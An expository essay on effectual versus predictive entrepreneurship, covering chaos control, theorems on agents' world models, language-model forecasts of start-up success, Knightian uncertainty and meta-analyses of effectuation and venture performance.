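Feedback can steady even a chaotic system, which follows fixed rules but magnifies small differences so quickly that long forecasts fail. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically contains many patterns that it would repeat forever if undisturbed, but the slightest disturbance drives it away from them. The researchers' method is to choose one of these patterns, wait until the system comes close to it, and then keep the system there with small adjustments. A controller can calculate the adjustments from records of the system's behavior near the pattern, without using the system's equations.

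A standard example of chaos shows how small the adjustments can be. It starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replaces it at each step with 4*x*(1 − *x*). An error of one in a million typically grows to cover most of the range in about twenty steps. If *x* is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. If *x* is slightly off, its distance from 0.75 roughly doubles at each step, like the lean of the broom, but *x* also alternates between above and below 0.75.

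Suppose the controller can change the multiplier 4 by up to 0.1. When *x* is 0.755, the next value would normally be about 0.740, twice as far from 0.75. Raising the multiplier to 4.053 for one step, a change of slightly more than 1%, makes the next value 0.7497. But the controller can correct *x* this way only when *x* is within about 0.009 of 0.75. Without intervention, *x* comes that close about once in seventy steps, so the controller may have to wait.

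A founder does something similar when she watches for a chance meeting or a surprise that she can use with little money. But the method can hold the system only in patterns the system already contains, and it works only if the controller knows which number to watch. Founders want to create products that don't yet exist, and they often don't know what to watch. Sarasvathy and her partner in Mumbai could have corrected their water-pump controllers if they had known to check the step that burned out the equipment. Feedback control is therefore good evidence that control does not require long forecasts, but weaker evidence that founders can control markets.

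### Does a good controller need a model of the world?

The broom-holder had to know roughly how the broom would respond to her hand. In 1970, the systems theorists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem about whether every good controller needs such knowledge. Their paper was titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If the title were right, nobody could control a market well without a model of it.

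The theorem proves much less than its title implies. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025), it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps outcomes as uniform as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed rule as a model of the system, but the rule may be to do the same thing in every state. The walker who carries an umbrella every day follows such a rule, and it contains no information about the weather.

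Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result about world models, meaning an agent's internal representations of how its environment responds to actions. The term is still used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a model. Richens and colleagues define a world model precisely as an estimate of the probability that an action taken in one state will lead to another state, which makes it a collection of conditional predictions.

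#### How the theorem works

The theorem applies to agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. An outsider can discover such an agent's conditional predictions just by giving it goals and watching what it does.

Suppose a lunch stall has a 30% chance of selling out on any day the agent runs it. The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals for 100 days at the stall, selling out on at most *k* days or on more than *k* days. The agent's first action shows which goal it chose. A capable agent will choose "more than" when *k* is 10 and "at most" when *k* is 60. It will switch when *k* is somewhere near 30, so the outsider can estimate the chance at about 30%. An agent with no information about the stall could not choose well for every value of *k*.

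Let *P* be the true probability of a result, *n* the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the outsider's estimate will be wrong by no more than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the lunch example, each day adds two steps to the goal and the agent's first action adds one, so *n* is 201. If the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the true 0.30. The limit on the error shrinks as the goals get longer. An agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long goals must therefore contain accurate conditional predictions, even if nobody designed it to have them.

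Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can see only in part. Choosing partly at random does not let an agent avoid learning how its environment works, but it does make the outsider's estimate less accurate.

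#### The exception for short-sighted agents

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action, an observer can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices. To choose between two actions, the agent only needs to know which is more likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether their chances of success are 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%.

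The rule *u* = −2*x* is similarly limited to one goal and one step ahead, so the theorem does not imply that the person holding the broom needs a general model of brooms. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could arise from such quick exchanges with the environment, because the world is its own best model. His view is compatible with the theorem for simple tasks, but not for agents that must handle many long ones.

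Effectual founders fall between these cases. They choose a next step they can afford, see who joins, and choose again, which looks short-sighted, but they also build companies over many years. They do not need the knowledge the theorem demands because they do not promise to reach whatever goal someone assigns them. An Indian cook who will accept a catering firm, a cookery school or a restaurant needs to know less than one who must end up with a restaurant.

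#### How far the theorem applies to markets

The proof also assumes an environment with a fixed list of states and actions, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. New markets break all these assumptions, because they have no fixed list of contents, like the urn of random objects, people change their minds, and a bankrupt founder may have no way back. The theorem therefore does not prove that founders need accurate models of their markets. It shows that somebody could reconstruct a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

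Effectual founders still face the problem even though markets are harder to model. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that cannot learn how its environment works has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks. It has to keep learning as it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the environment responds.

### How much prediction can control replace?

Control can replace long unconditional forecasts when feedback is quick, mistakes are small enough to correct, and the founder knows roughly what her actions will do. The cook who sells lunches to offices meets these conditions. If she brings 20 lunches and sells 12, she can bring 14 the next day. She can do this without ever knowing how many lunches the city would buy in a year.

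If the founder signed a ten-year lease on a restaurant, she would owe the same rent each month even if customers stopped coming, so she could correct much less of a mistake about demand. She would then need a forecast of demand over several years, or a landlord who let her leave early. A founder may therefore need a forecast for one decision but not for another in the same uncertain market. Effectual founders can reduce this need by renting by the month, selling before they build and finding partners to share the cost, but each of these has a drawback. For example, a landlord will usually charge more for a shorter lease.

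She would need some conditional predictions in either case. She would have to expect that the food will be safe to eat by noon, that a lower price will not drive customers away, and that people who have paid for lunch will not demand a different one. Most of these predictions are so ordinary that founders hardly notice making them, which may be why they can sincerely tell a researcher they do not believe in prediction. Sarasvathy is right that control can replace market forecasts, but wrong if she means that it makes all prediction irrelevant.

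Flexible goals reduce the need further. In the broom model with a limit of 10 mm and no noise, the holder can keep the broom at any lean up to 10 mm, not only upright. Holding it at 9 mm takes a steady correction of 9 mm, which leaves only 1 mm for surprises. Founders who accept many different outcomes likewise have more ways to succeed with the same resources, but they can't decide in advance where they will end up. Anyone with a fixed goal, which might include an advanced AI, would have to know more about how the world responds or have more power to change it.

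## How far can the fate of a new venture be forecast?

A founder's reasons for avoiding forecasts depend partly on how accurate the forecasts are. Forecasts of which ventures will succeed have come from judges, investors, statistical programs and language models. Some have been more accurate than chance, but none of these sources can reliably identify the ventures that will succeed.

### Human judges

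In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared three ways of predicting how entrants in a Nigerian business-plan competition would fare: the judges' scores, simple models by economists, and machine learning. The economists' models used a few facts, such as the owner's gender, age, education and ability, and the type of business. The machine-learning models could use everything in the application forms and a baseline survey.

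Three years later, the judges' scores for the winners had no correlation with survival, employment, sales or profits, although higher-scoring winners had received larger grants, which should have helped them. According to McKenzie's summary for the World Bank, the scores were also of almost no use in predicting how entrants who did not win would do. Men in their thirties who did well on the Raven test, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, were more likely to succeed. Machine learning was no better on average than a model with a single predictor, and all the methods predicted poorly.

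Experienced people have done better with some kinds of venture. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2019) studied 251 entrepreneurs, investors and executives who rated 537 ventures in high-growth industries. The raters read short summaries without meeting the founders, and the founders never saw the ratings, so a good rating could not have encouraged them. The ratings contained useful information beyond the facts in the summaries, but only for hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. An earlier version of the paper found no evidence that experts could judge consumer web or enterprise software ventures. It also found that the raters did not need scientific or industry expertise to do well as a group.

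This difference between industries matters for effectuation because experts could judge the ventures that are often hardest to start small, such as a medical device that needs years of research, but not web ventures, which a founder can often try out cheaply. Venturing, the imaginary computer game in Sarasvathy's recordings, was closer to a web venture, so the founders who distrusted the forecasts for it may have had good reason.

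### Language models that pick founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on the records of 9,000 founders, most of whom had started American companies between 2010 and 2018. The models used anonymous profiles of the founders' education, jobs and earlier ventures to predict whether each new company would succeed.

Success meant a sale or stock-market listing at more than $500 million, or more than $500 million in funding. The failures had raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start, then went eight years without a sale, a listing or substantial further funding. A company that sold for $50 million fits neither definition, so the models only had to separate extremes, which is easier than classifying the full range of companies.

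Chen and colleagues measured precision (*P*), the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall (*R*), the share of all successful founders that the model picked. They combined the two in a score called *F*₀.₅, which equals 1.25*PR*/(0.25*P* + *R*). This score gives precision more weight because they consider making a bad investment costlier than missing a good one.

The table compares four of the models with three simpler methods. Ihlamur (2026) tested two of the simpler methods in *When Career Data Runs Out*: a statistical model built on 28 features of founders' careers, and a rule that picks any founder who has already sold a company or taken one public.

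| Method | Precision | Recall | *F*₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick every founder | 9% | 100% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |
| Ihlamur's statistical model | 32.8% | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| Pick founders with an earlier sale or listing | 36% | 16% | 28.9% |

GPT-4o had the best score of the nine language models. It made about 450 picks and found 131 of the 810 successful founders. A larger share of DeepSeek-V3's picks succeeded (24 of 42), but it made far fewer. The one-line rule scored higher than all nine models, though Ihlamur tested it on only 900 founders. Its precision in the table is calculated from its score and recall.

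The rule works because past success helps predict future success, as it did for the repeat founders Gompers and colleagues studied. In Ihlamur's training data, 8.5% of founders who had never sold a company or taken one public succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those who had done so once and 60% of those who had done so twice. But 84% of the successful founders he checked had never done either, and he could hardly tell them apart from the founders who failed.

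Ihlamur concludes that he reached the limit of what can be learned from career records, because the records leave out the idea, the timing and the rest of the team. That conclusion is doubtful, because other researchers had already scored 34.0% and 36.6% on the same benchmark with systems built for the task. The nine language models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

#### Do the models beat investors?

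Of comparable American start-ups, 1.9% become successes this large. The rate for start-ups chosen by leading venture capital firms is 5.6%, or 2.9 times as high. In VCBench, 29.1% of GPT-4o's predictions of success were correct, which is 3.2 times the overall success rate in that benchmark. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o did better than the investors.

The share of successful founders in VCBench, however, is nearly five times that in the real world. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successful founders and about 3.9% of the others. If it did the same where only 1.9% succeed, correct picks would make up 0.162 × 0.019 = 0.31% of all founders, and mistaken picks 0.039 × 0.981 = 3.8%. Only about 7% of its picks would then succeed, though that would still beat the leading firms.

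Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that investors can choose only among the companies they can reach and face stiff competition for the best ones. A model has neither constraint. Because large funding rounds count as success, a model may also score well partly by predicting whom investors like.

### Checking for leaked outcomes

A language model may have read about a company's success during training. To measure this risk, Chen and colleagues asked models to name 300 successful founders from their career records. When only the founders' names were hidden, a model with web search identified 77% of them. When the researchers also removed details such as companies, universities, places and exact dates, it identified 15%. For a model without web search, the share fell from 17% to 1.3%.

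GPT-4o's precision was 46% on the records with only the names removed, compared with 29% on the less detailed records. The extra detail may explain some of the difference, but Chen and colleagues suspect that more of it comes from the model recognising founders.

Hiding names does not remove general hindsight. The profiles still give the founder's industry, and a model may have learned in training which industries did well after 2010, which an investor in 2010 did not know. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that cleaning a dataset is not enough when a model has already learned the answers.

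Restricting a model's web searches to older pages does not solve the problem either. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark of general forecasting questions, tested three search services with date filters. The first gave no dates for its results. The second let through undated results, which made up 61% of its total, and 12% of the third's results were from after the cutoff.

With the first two services, a Gemini model achieved Brier scores of 0.137 and 0.080. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. No model did as well on evidence that the researchers had captured before the answers were known. The market did better than the models on that evidence, but it did not match those two scores either. A study that lets a model search the web for a start-up's past can therefore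 greatly overstate the model's skill.

### Forecasts filed in advance

The safest test is to forecast something that has not happened yet. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) did this with 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. They filed the forecasts publicly before the results were known. Twenty language models read anonymous summaries that left out the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects twice and predicted which would raise more.

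The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. The rankings of three investors with MBA training had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. A combined ranking from 346 managers reached 0.19, though each manager compared only three pairs and each model compared all of them.

The sample is small, and the gap between the best model and the best investor narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). The models' correlations were slightly lower on a second sample of 26 projects. Csaszar and colleagues also report the best investor's accuracy on pairs as 60% in one place and 67% in another, though the higher figure fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

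Picking out the biggest earners may matter more to an investor than average accuracy, because the projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926. The managers' ranking was worse overall than the best investor's, but their top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices.

These results are good evidence that language models can sometimes forecast demand for products that did not exist when the models were trained. But the founders had already designed the products and written their sales pitches, and the campaigns closed within weeks. A founder deciding what to build needs a forecast much earlier, and a successful campaign does not guarantee a lasting company.

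Publicity may also predict early success. In *YC Bench*, Benhenda (2026) ranked 196 start-ups in one group at the accelerator Y Combinator by how often Google results had mentioned them before applications closed. The top 20 included six of the 11 start-ups for which he later had figures on revenue, users or orders, while a random 20 would include about one. The top 20 also included 14 of the 20 start-ups with the best overall scores, but that result is partly circular because most of those scores used later Google mentions.

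### Is an unpredictable venture an unknowable one?

None of these studies shows that ventures face Knightian uncertainty. If every start-up had a 2% chance of great success, nobody could pick the winners, yet an investor who backed a thousand could expect about 20. That would be ordinary risk, like drawing from the urn with a known mix of balls. Predictions can also be poor because the forecaster lacked information that somebody else had.

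Packard, Clark and Klein (2017) therefore classify uncertainty by what the founder can list. Her options are "closed" if she can list everything she could do, and "open" if she cannot. The outcomes can be closed or open in the same way:

- *Risk and ambiguity.* Both lists are closed. She faces risk if she knows the probabilities and ambiguity if she does not.
- *Creative uncertainty.* The outcomes are closed but the options are open. A founder may know that a patient will either recover or not, while the possible treatments include many that nobody has invented.
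- *Environmental uncertainty.* The options are closed but the outcomes are open. A founder with a finished product may be choosing between selling online and through shops, without being able to list how customers and rivals might respond.
- *Absolute uncertainty.* Both lists are open.

A venture can move between these types. Once a founder settles on a design, she faces less creative uncertainty, but customers may still surprise her.

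In VCBench, a model chooses between "success" and "failure" for a company that already exists, so both lists in the classification are closed. This suits an investor, who can ask whether a company will be worth more than $500 million without listing everything it might sell. The founder has to decide what to sell, and a good score on VCBench does not show that a model could help her with that.

#### The case for predicting anyway

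Rapp and Olbrich argue that prediction remains useful under Knightian uncertainty. A founder who cannot know the probabilities still has to judge what might happen, and planning can structure the problem enough for her to do so.

Suppose an Indian cook is considering premises that rent for $4,000 a month, and she earns $5 on each lunch before rent. To cover the rent, she needs to sell 800 lunches a month, or about 36 on each of 22 working days. She may have no idea how likely she is to sell 36, but she knows to turn the premises down if they can serve only 25 people a day. If she already sells 60 lunches a day from a borrowed counter, the rent looks much safer.

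This is a good reason to make rough calculations, which effectual founders can do too. It is a weaker reason to trust a detailed plan, because a plan covers only what the founder thought to include. The cook, for example, would not have learned from her calculation that a pandemic would empty the offices.

### Can AI reduce Knightian uncertainty?

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, argue that Knightian uncertainty limits what AI can do for entrepreneurs. They divide it into four connected problems, which are roughly as follows:

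- *Actor ignorance.* Founders lack knowledge that bears on their decisions.
- *Practical indeterminism.* Nobody can work out from the present what will happen next.
- *Agentic novelty.* People think of new things and act on them.
- *Competitive recursion.* Rivals try to anticipate one another, and each changes plans in response.

Even an excellent forecast of a business opportunity would become less useful as more competitors got it, a problem called competitive recursion. If a program told every caterer in a city that one office district was short of lunches, they might all go there and end the shortage.

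Townsend and colleagues attribute these limits to computational irreducibility, meaning that there is no shortcut for finding out how a process will end. For example, the final position in a game between two chess programs can generally be found only by playing the game. But if one program is known to be much stronger, it is still possible to predict which will win. Similarly, irreducibility rules out predicting a market's history in detail, but it may still be possible to make a useful forecast of a single result, such as which of two Kickstarter projects will raise more.

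Felin and Holweg are also sceptical in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). According to Csaszar and colleagues, critics of this kind argue that AI learns from existing data, whereas an original strategy needs a theory about things for which data often do not exist yet. The Kickstarter results weaken the claim that AI cannot judge new products, but they do not test whether AI could have thought of those products, or judged them when almost everyone thought they were absurd.

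Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues reply in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (2024) that the concept itself needs rethinking. It does need a clearer test, because if people say after every successful forecast that the uncertainty was never Knightian, no result could count against the view that AI cannot predict under Knightian uncertainty. Sceptics would need to say in advance which questions they think no forecaster can answer better than chance.

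In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh suggest that AI can help people scan their surroundings, define problems, combine ideas into new options and model scenarios. Townsend and colleagues could accept much of this, because a tool that finds overlooked facts reduces ignorance even if the future is still undetermined.

#### Missing facts and an open future

A related dispute is about which kinds of uncertainty people can reduce. Packard and Clark distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing facts that somebody could find out, from aleatory uncertainty, which exists because the future is not yet settled. They recommend prediction for epistemic uncertainty and non-predictive methods for aleatory uncertainty. Sarasvathy's burnt-out pump controllers involved epistemic uncertainty, because the step her design missed already existed. Netscape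 faced aleatory uncertainty before Microsoft decided to include a browser with Windows, because there was not yet a decision to discover.

In a reply to the management scholar Richard Arend, Packard and Clark (2020) describe an "epistemic camp" that believes all uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If that camp is right, better AI could in principle keep reducing uncertainty. But some uncertainty would remain even with perfect knowledge of the present if the future is partly undetermined.

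Holmes and Westgren object that epistemic and aleatory uncertainty do not correspond to uncertainty that people can and cannot reduce. Packard and Clark (2020) respond in *Mitigating versus Managing Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty*, but the objection has force. A founder may have no way to learn a rival's secret plan, even though the plan already exists. A customer's future choice is still open, but signing a contract makes it much less so. Stakeholder commitments can therefore reduce uncertainty that research cannot.

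### How accurate would forecasts have to be?

Welter and Kim (2018) compared causal and effectual reasoning in a computer simulation. In such models, simulated entrepreneurs search a landscape where each position is a combination of business choices and its height is how well that combination performs. The landscape can have many peaks because the choices affect one another. A high price may work with personal service and fail without it. An entrepreneur who relies on a wrong forecast can head for a peak that does not exist.

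The simulated entrepreneurs who reasoned effectually did better under uncertainty, as the theory predicts, but they also did better under risk. Causal reasoning did better only when forecasts were highly accurate. If this holds for real markets, Sarasvathy may have been too cautious in limiting the theory mainly to Knightian uncertainty. But a simulation's programmers decide how much a wrong forecast harms a venture, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

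A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a founder earns $100,000 if she builds for the right market and loses $40,000 if she builds for the wrong one, while effectual reasoning would earn her $20,000 on average. If her forecast is right with probability *a*, relying on it is better when

100,000*a* − 40,000(1 − *a*) > 20,000,

which means that *a* must exceed about 43%. If building for the wrong market costs $200,000 instead, *a* must exceed about 73%. No single level of accuracy is enough for every venture.

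The measured accuracies are hard to compare with such thresholds. A model that correctly ranks 79% of Kickstarter pairs might help a founder choose between two finished designs, but picking the best of thirty is much harder. The 7% precision estimated for GPT-4o is for predicting enormous successes, and many founders would be happy with a much smaller success.

### When in doubt, treat the future as unpredictable?

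When expert founders cannot tell whether a market is predictable, they tend to assume it isn't. The table gives hypothetical losses for each way of being wrong.

| | The market is predictable | The market is unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| She relies on the forecast | No mistake | She builds for the wrong market and loses $90,000 |
| She ignores the forecast | She starts too small and misses $30,000 in profit | No mistake |

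If *r* is the chance that the market is predictable, relying on the forecast costs her 90,000(1 − *r*) dollars on average, and ignoring it costs 30,000*r*. She should therefore ignore it unless *r* is above 75%. With costs like these, the experts' policy is sensible even if most of the markets she faces are predictable.

If the costs were reversed, she should rely on the forecast whenever *r* exceeded 25%. They could be reversed in a fast-growing market where rivals would sign up all the distributors if she started late, and where she could sell her equipment if the forecast was wrong. The policy is therefore a good default only for founders who would lose more by trusting a bad forecast than by ignoring a good one.

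The evidence on experts' ratings suggests that the weight a founder gives them should also depend on the industry. An expert's dislike of an idea for a consumer website is little reason to abandon a cheap trial. A founder planning a medical device has more reason to listen, because experts have shown some skill at judging such ventures and she may have to spend a lot before she learns anything from customers.

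A founder can also take a forecast into account without letting it dictate what she does. If she learns that about one funded start-up in fifty becomes a huge success, she can't tell whether hers will be the one, but she can decide not to mortgage her house on the assumption that it will.

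## Do ventures run this way perform better?

In most surveys, founders who report effectual behaviour rate their ventures' performance somewhat higher than other founders do. Founders who report a lot of planning also give somewhat higher ratings, and the surveys usually leave out ventures that have closed. These surveys are therefore weak evidence that effectuation itself improves performance.

### Measuring effectuation with a questionnaire

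Each of Sarasvathy's recordings took about two hours, including an interview. Researchers who want to compare hundreds of firms use questionnaires instead. Gaylen Chandler and colleagues published a popular one in 2011. Founders look back on how they started their businesses and say how strongly they agree with a series of statements. The table paraphrases one statement from each part of the questionnaire.

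| Part | What a typical statement says |
|---|---|
| Experimentation | We tried several approaches until we found a business model that worked |
| Affordable loss | We were careful not to commit more than we could afford to lose |
| Flexibility | We let the business evolve as opportunities emerged |
| Pre-commitments | We used agreements with customers and suppliers to reduce uncertainty |
| Causal reasoning | We researched target markets and analysed our competitors |

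Chandler and colleagues first assumed that the effectual statements all reflected one way of thinking, so a founder who agreed with one should tend to agree with the others. *Entrepreneurial Effectuation* (Perry, Chandler and Markova, 2012) reports that the causal statements did follow this pattern, but the effectual ones split into the four parts in the table. Pre-commitments were also correlated with causal reasoning.

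Chandler and colleagues then proposed that the four parts make up effectuation much as savings, a house and a pension make up a person's wealth, so the parts need not rise and fall together. But an average of the parts can then hide differences. A founder who strictly limits her losses and never changes her plans can get the same score as one who risks everything and changes her plans every week.

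Later researchers have found more agreement between the parts. In *Get It Together!* (2018), Smolka, Verheul and colleagues used an adapted version with 12 effectual statements and five causal ones. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which usually runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people answer a group of statements in similar ways. The 12 effectual statements together scored 0.88, above the minimum of 0.7 that researchers often want.

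However, founders with high effectual scores also tended to have high causal scores, with a correlation of 0.58. Many founders may use both approaches, as Sarasvathy expects. But the correlation could also arise partly because some people agree more readily than others with any statement in a questionnaire. Researchers can guard against this by reversing some statements, so that agreeing lowers the score. Smolka and colleagues dropped a reversed statement about experimentation because it did not fit well with the others.

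The questionnaire also matches the theory only loosely. It has no separate part for starting from one's means, and it counts experimentation as effectual, although Sarasvathy distinguishes effectuation from trial and error. A founder could try five business models, choose each one using a sales forecast, and still score highly on experimentation.

### What the meta-analyses found

*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined results from studies in the *Journal of Business Venturing* covering 9,897 new ventures. Three of the principles were positively related to performance: starting from one's means, forming partnerships and making use of surprises. Affordable loss had a slightly negative relationship with performance that was not statistically significant.

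Few researchers had measured effectuation by then, so Read and colleagues recoded variables that others had collected for different purposes. To measure partnerships, they used variables such as how many alliances a firm had, how many outsiders sat on its board and how much it relied on external technology. Perry and colleagues point out that probably none of the original researchers had thought of these variables as measures of effectuation.

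This is a serious weakness, because a firm can have many alliances without being effectual. A causal founder may choose a goal and then sign up the partners it requires, and an established firm may attract partners because it is already doing well. The measures of means have a similar problem. Founders with more knowledge and contacts did better, even when the knowledge had nothing to do with starting a venture, but these resources would also help a founder who planned everything. The analysis shows that having means and partners goes with better performance, which few people would dispute, but it is much weaker evidence on whether founders should start from their means instead of from a goal.

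Later meta-analyses could draw on studies designed to measure effectuation. *The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021) found a generally positive relationship between effectuation and firm performance, which was stronger in high-tech industries, in emerging countries and among older firms. The results for high-tech industries and emerging countries fit the theory if those markets are harder to predict. The result for older firms is surprising, because Sarasvathy expects effectual reasoning to matter most at the beginning, before a firm and its market are established.

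*The impact of decision-making styles on firm performance* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 studies with a total sample of 11,600. Both effectual and causal reasoning were positively related to performance, effectual reasoning slightly more strongly. This gives little support for abandoning planning. Smolka and colleagues also cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa, in which business planning was positively related to the performance of small firms.

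A smaller meta-analysis, *Effectuation and Causation Decision-Making*, narrowed 448 articles to 12 studies with complete data. It reports an overall effect of −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.82).

#### Why an average can mislead

Besides the average result of a meta-analysis, a founder needs to know how much results vary between studies, which researchers call heterogeneity. Suppose ten studies have an average correlation of 0.2 between effectuation and performance. All ten might have found about 0.2, or five might have found 0.5 and the other five −0.1. In the second case, effectuation goes with better performance in some settings and worse performance in others, and the average describes neither group of studies.

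Zhang and colleagues found that the relationships varied with the industry, the country's level of development, the firm's size and age, and how researchers measured performance. The variation by measure is troubling because a real benefit may appear under one definition of performance but not another.

The results also depend on how researchers carry out the meta-analysis. Rauch, Saeed and Frese (2025), in *Decoding evidence-based entrepreneurship*, reviewed 90 meta-analyses in the field and suggested improvements to, among other things, how researchers find studies, assess heterogeneity and have a second person check the coding. That check matters particularly for an analysis like Read and colleagues', because someone has to decide whether an outsider on the board counts as an effectual partner.

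### Student founders in 25 countries

Smolka and colleagues studied whether founders gain by combining the two approaches. They used a 2011 international career survey of 93,265 students. Of these students, 2,207 were running a business they had founded, and 1,453 of those founders had answered all the necessary questions. Their average age was 31, and nearly half had no employees. Median annual sales were €12,539.

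The founders rated their sales, market share and profit against their competitors' on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). Smolka and colleagues estimated how strongly each approach was related to the average rating, after allowing for the founder's age, experience and working hours and the firm's age, size, industry and region. A coefficient of 0.10 in the table means founders one standard deviation higher on that measure rated their performance 0.10 standard deviations higher.

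| Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 0.23 |
| Effectual reasoning, all parts together | 0.12 |
| Pre-commitments | 0.13 |
| Flexibility | 0.10 |
| Experimentation | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Affordable loss | −0.06 |

Effectual reasoning is weakly related to performance. At a correlation of 0.12, if we pick two founders at random, the one with the higher effectual score will also have the higher performance rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship between causal reasoning and performance was nearly twice as strong.

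The parts are also related to performance in different directions, so averaging them hides differences between founders. Suppose one founder is a standard deviation above average on flexibility and a standard deviation below on affordable loss, and another is the opposite. Their overall effectual scores would be about the same, but the coefficients predict that the first will rate her performance about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the second rates hers.

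Pre-commitments, the part of effectuation most strongly linked to performance, overlap with the result they are supposed to explain. A founder whose customers commit in advance has already made some sales, so we would expect her to rate her sales higher. The link fits Sarasvathy's advice to seek commitments, but it may only mean that founders with a product people want get commitments more easily.

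#### Does it help to use both?

Smolka and colleagues' main finding was that the two approaches reinforced each other. They found a coefficient of 0.09 for the product of each founder's causal and effectual scores. Roughly, one extra standard deviation of effectual reasoning goes with a rating 0.21 standard deviations higher among founders who plan a lot (0.12 + 0.09), but only 0.03 higher among those who plan little (0.12 − 0.09). When they examined the parts of effectual reasoning separately, only experimentation clearly reinforced causal reasoning. For example, a founder might have a production schedule for the year but change the product as customers respond to it.

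A second comparison suggests instead that effectual founders might gain from more planning, but not that planners would gain from more effectuation. Smolka and colleagues divided 1,999 founders into three groups. About 74% had similar scores for both approaches, 20% were mainly effectual and 7% were mainly causal. The mainly effectual founders reported worse performance than those with similar scores, while the mainly causal founders reported about the same performance as that group. The mainly causal group had only about 136 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The group with similar scores also included founders who did little of either, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of using both.

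### Newer surveys

One of the strongest recent surveys did not find that the two approaches reinforce each other. In *Turning decision-making logic into international performance among SMEs*, Yang, Gabrielsson and colleagues (2025) studied 489 small and medium-sized firms from China, Finland and New Zealand that sold abroad. They measured all five effectual principles and five causal counterparts, so their questionnaire is closer to the theory than Chandler's.

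Effectual and causal reasoning were about equally related to how well managers thought their firm was doing abroad, with coefficients of 0.269 and 0.266. These are larger than most of the coefficients from the student founders. The product of the two scores had no significant relationship with performance (*p* = 0.45). Yang and colleagues suggest that using both approaches takes extra time and unusually wide experience. The firms they studied could be up to 35 years old, so the result may not apply to start-ups. *Striking the balance* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research supports both the view that the approaches complement each other and the view that one can replace the other.

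Yang and colleagues also investigated how effectual reasoning might improve performance. In their model, entrepreneurial marketing, which includes seeking opportunities abroad, staying close to customers and using other firms' resources, could explain the whole relationship. Effectual reasoning was more strongly related to this kind of marketing in Chinese firms than in Finnish and New Zealand ones, and more strongly in firms that sold services. Yang and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty. But China was the only developing country in the survey, so any other difference between China and the other two countries could explain why the relationship was stronger in Chinese firms.

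They also checked some of their results against company accounts, which few such studies do. They could get accounts only for the Finnish firms, where those that did more entrepreneurial marketing tended to improve their profit margins more afterward. This is better evidence than a manager's opinion, but it concerns marketing and does not show that effectual firms became more profitable.

Osuigwe (2025), in *Effectual flexibility and venture performance*, surveyed 685 South African ventures and found that greater flexibility went with greater satisfaction with growth and profits. He measured only one part of effectuation and collected the answers in February and March 2020. A second survey a year later would have been a much stronger test of the lemonade principle, because it could have shown whether the more flexible ventures coped better with the pandemic.

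### Angel investors

In 2009, Wiltbank, Read, Dew and Sarasvathy studied angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. They asked the investors questions about imaginary scenarios to find out whether they emphasised prediction or control, then compared the answers with how the investors' past investments had turned out. Perry and colleagues report that investors who emphasised control had fewer failures than those who emphasised prediction, but just as many very large successes.

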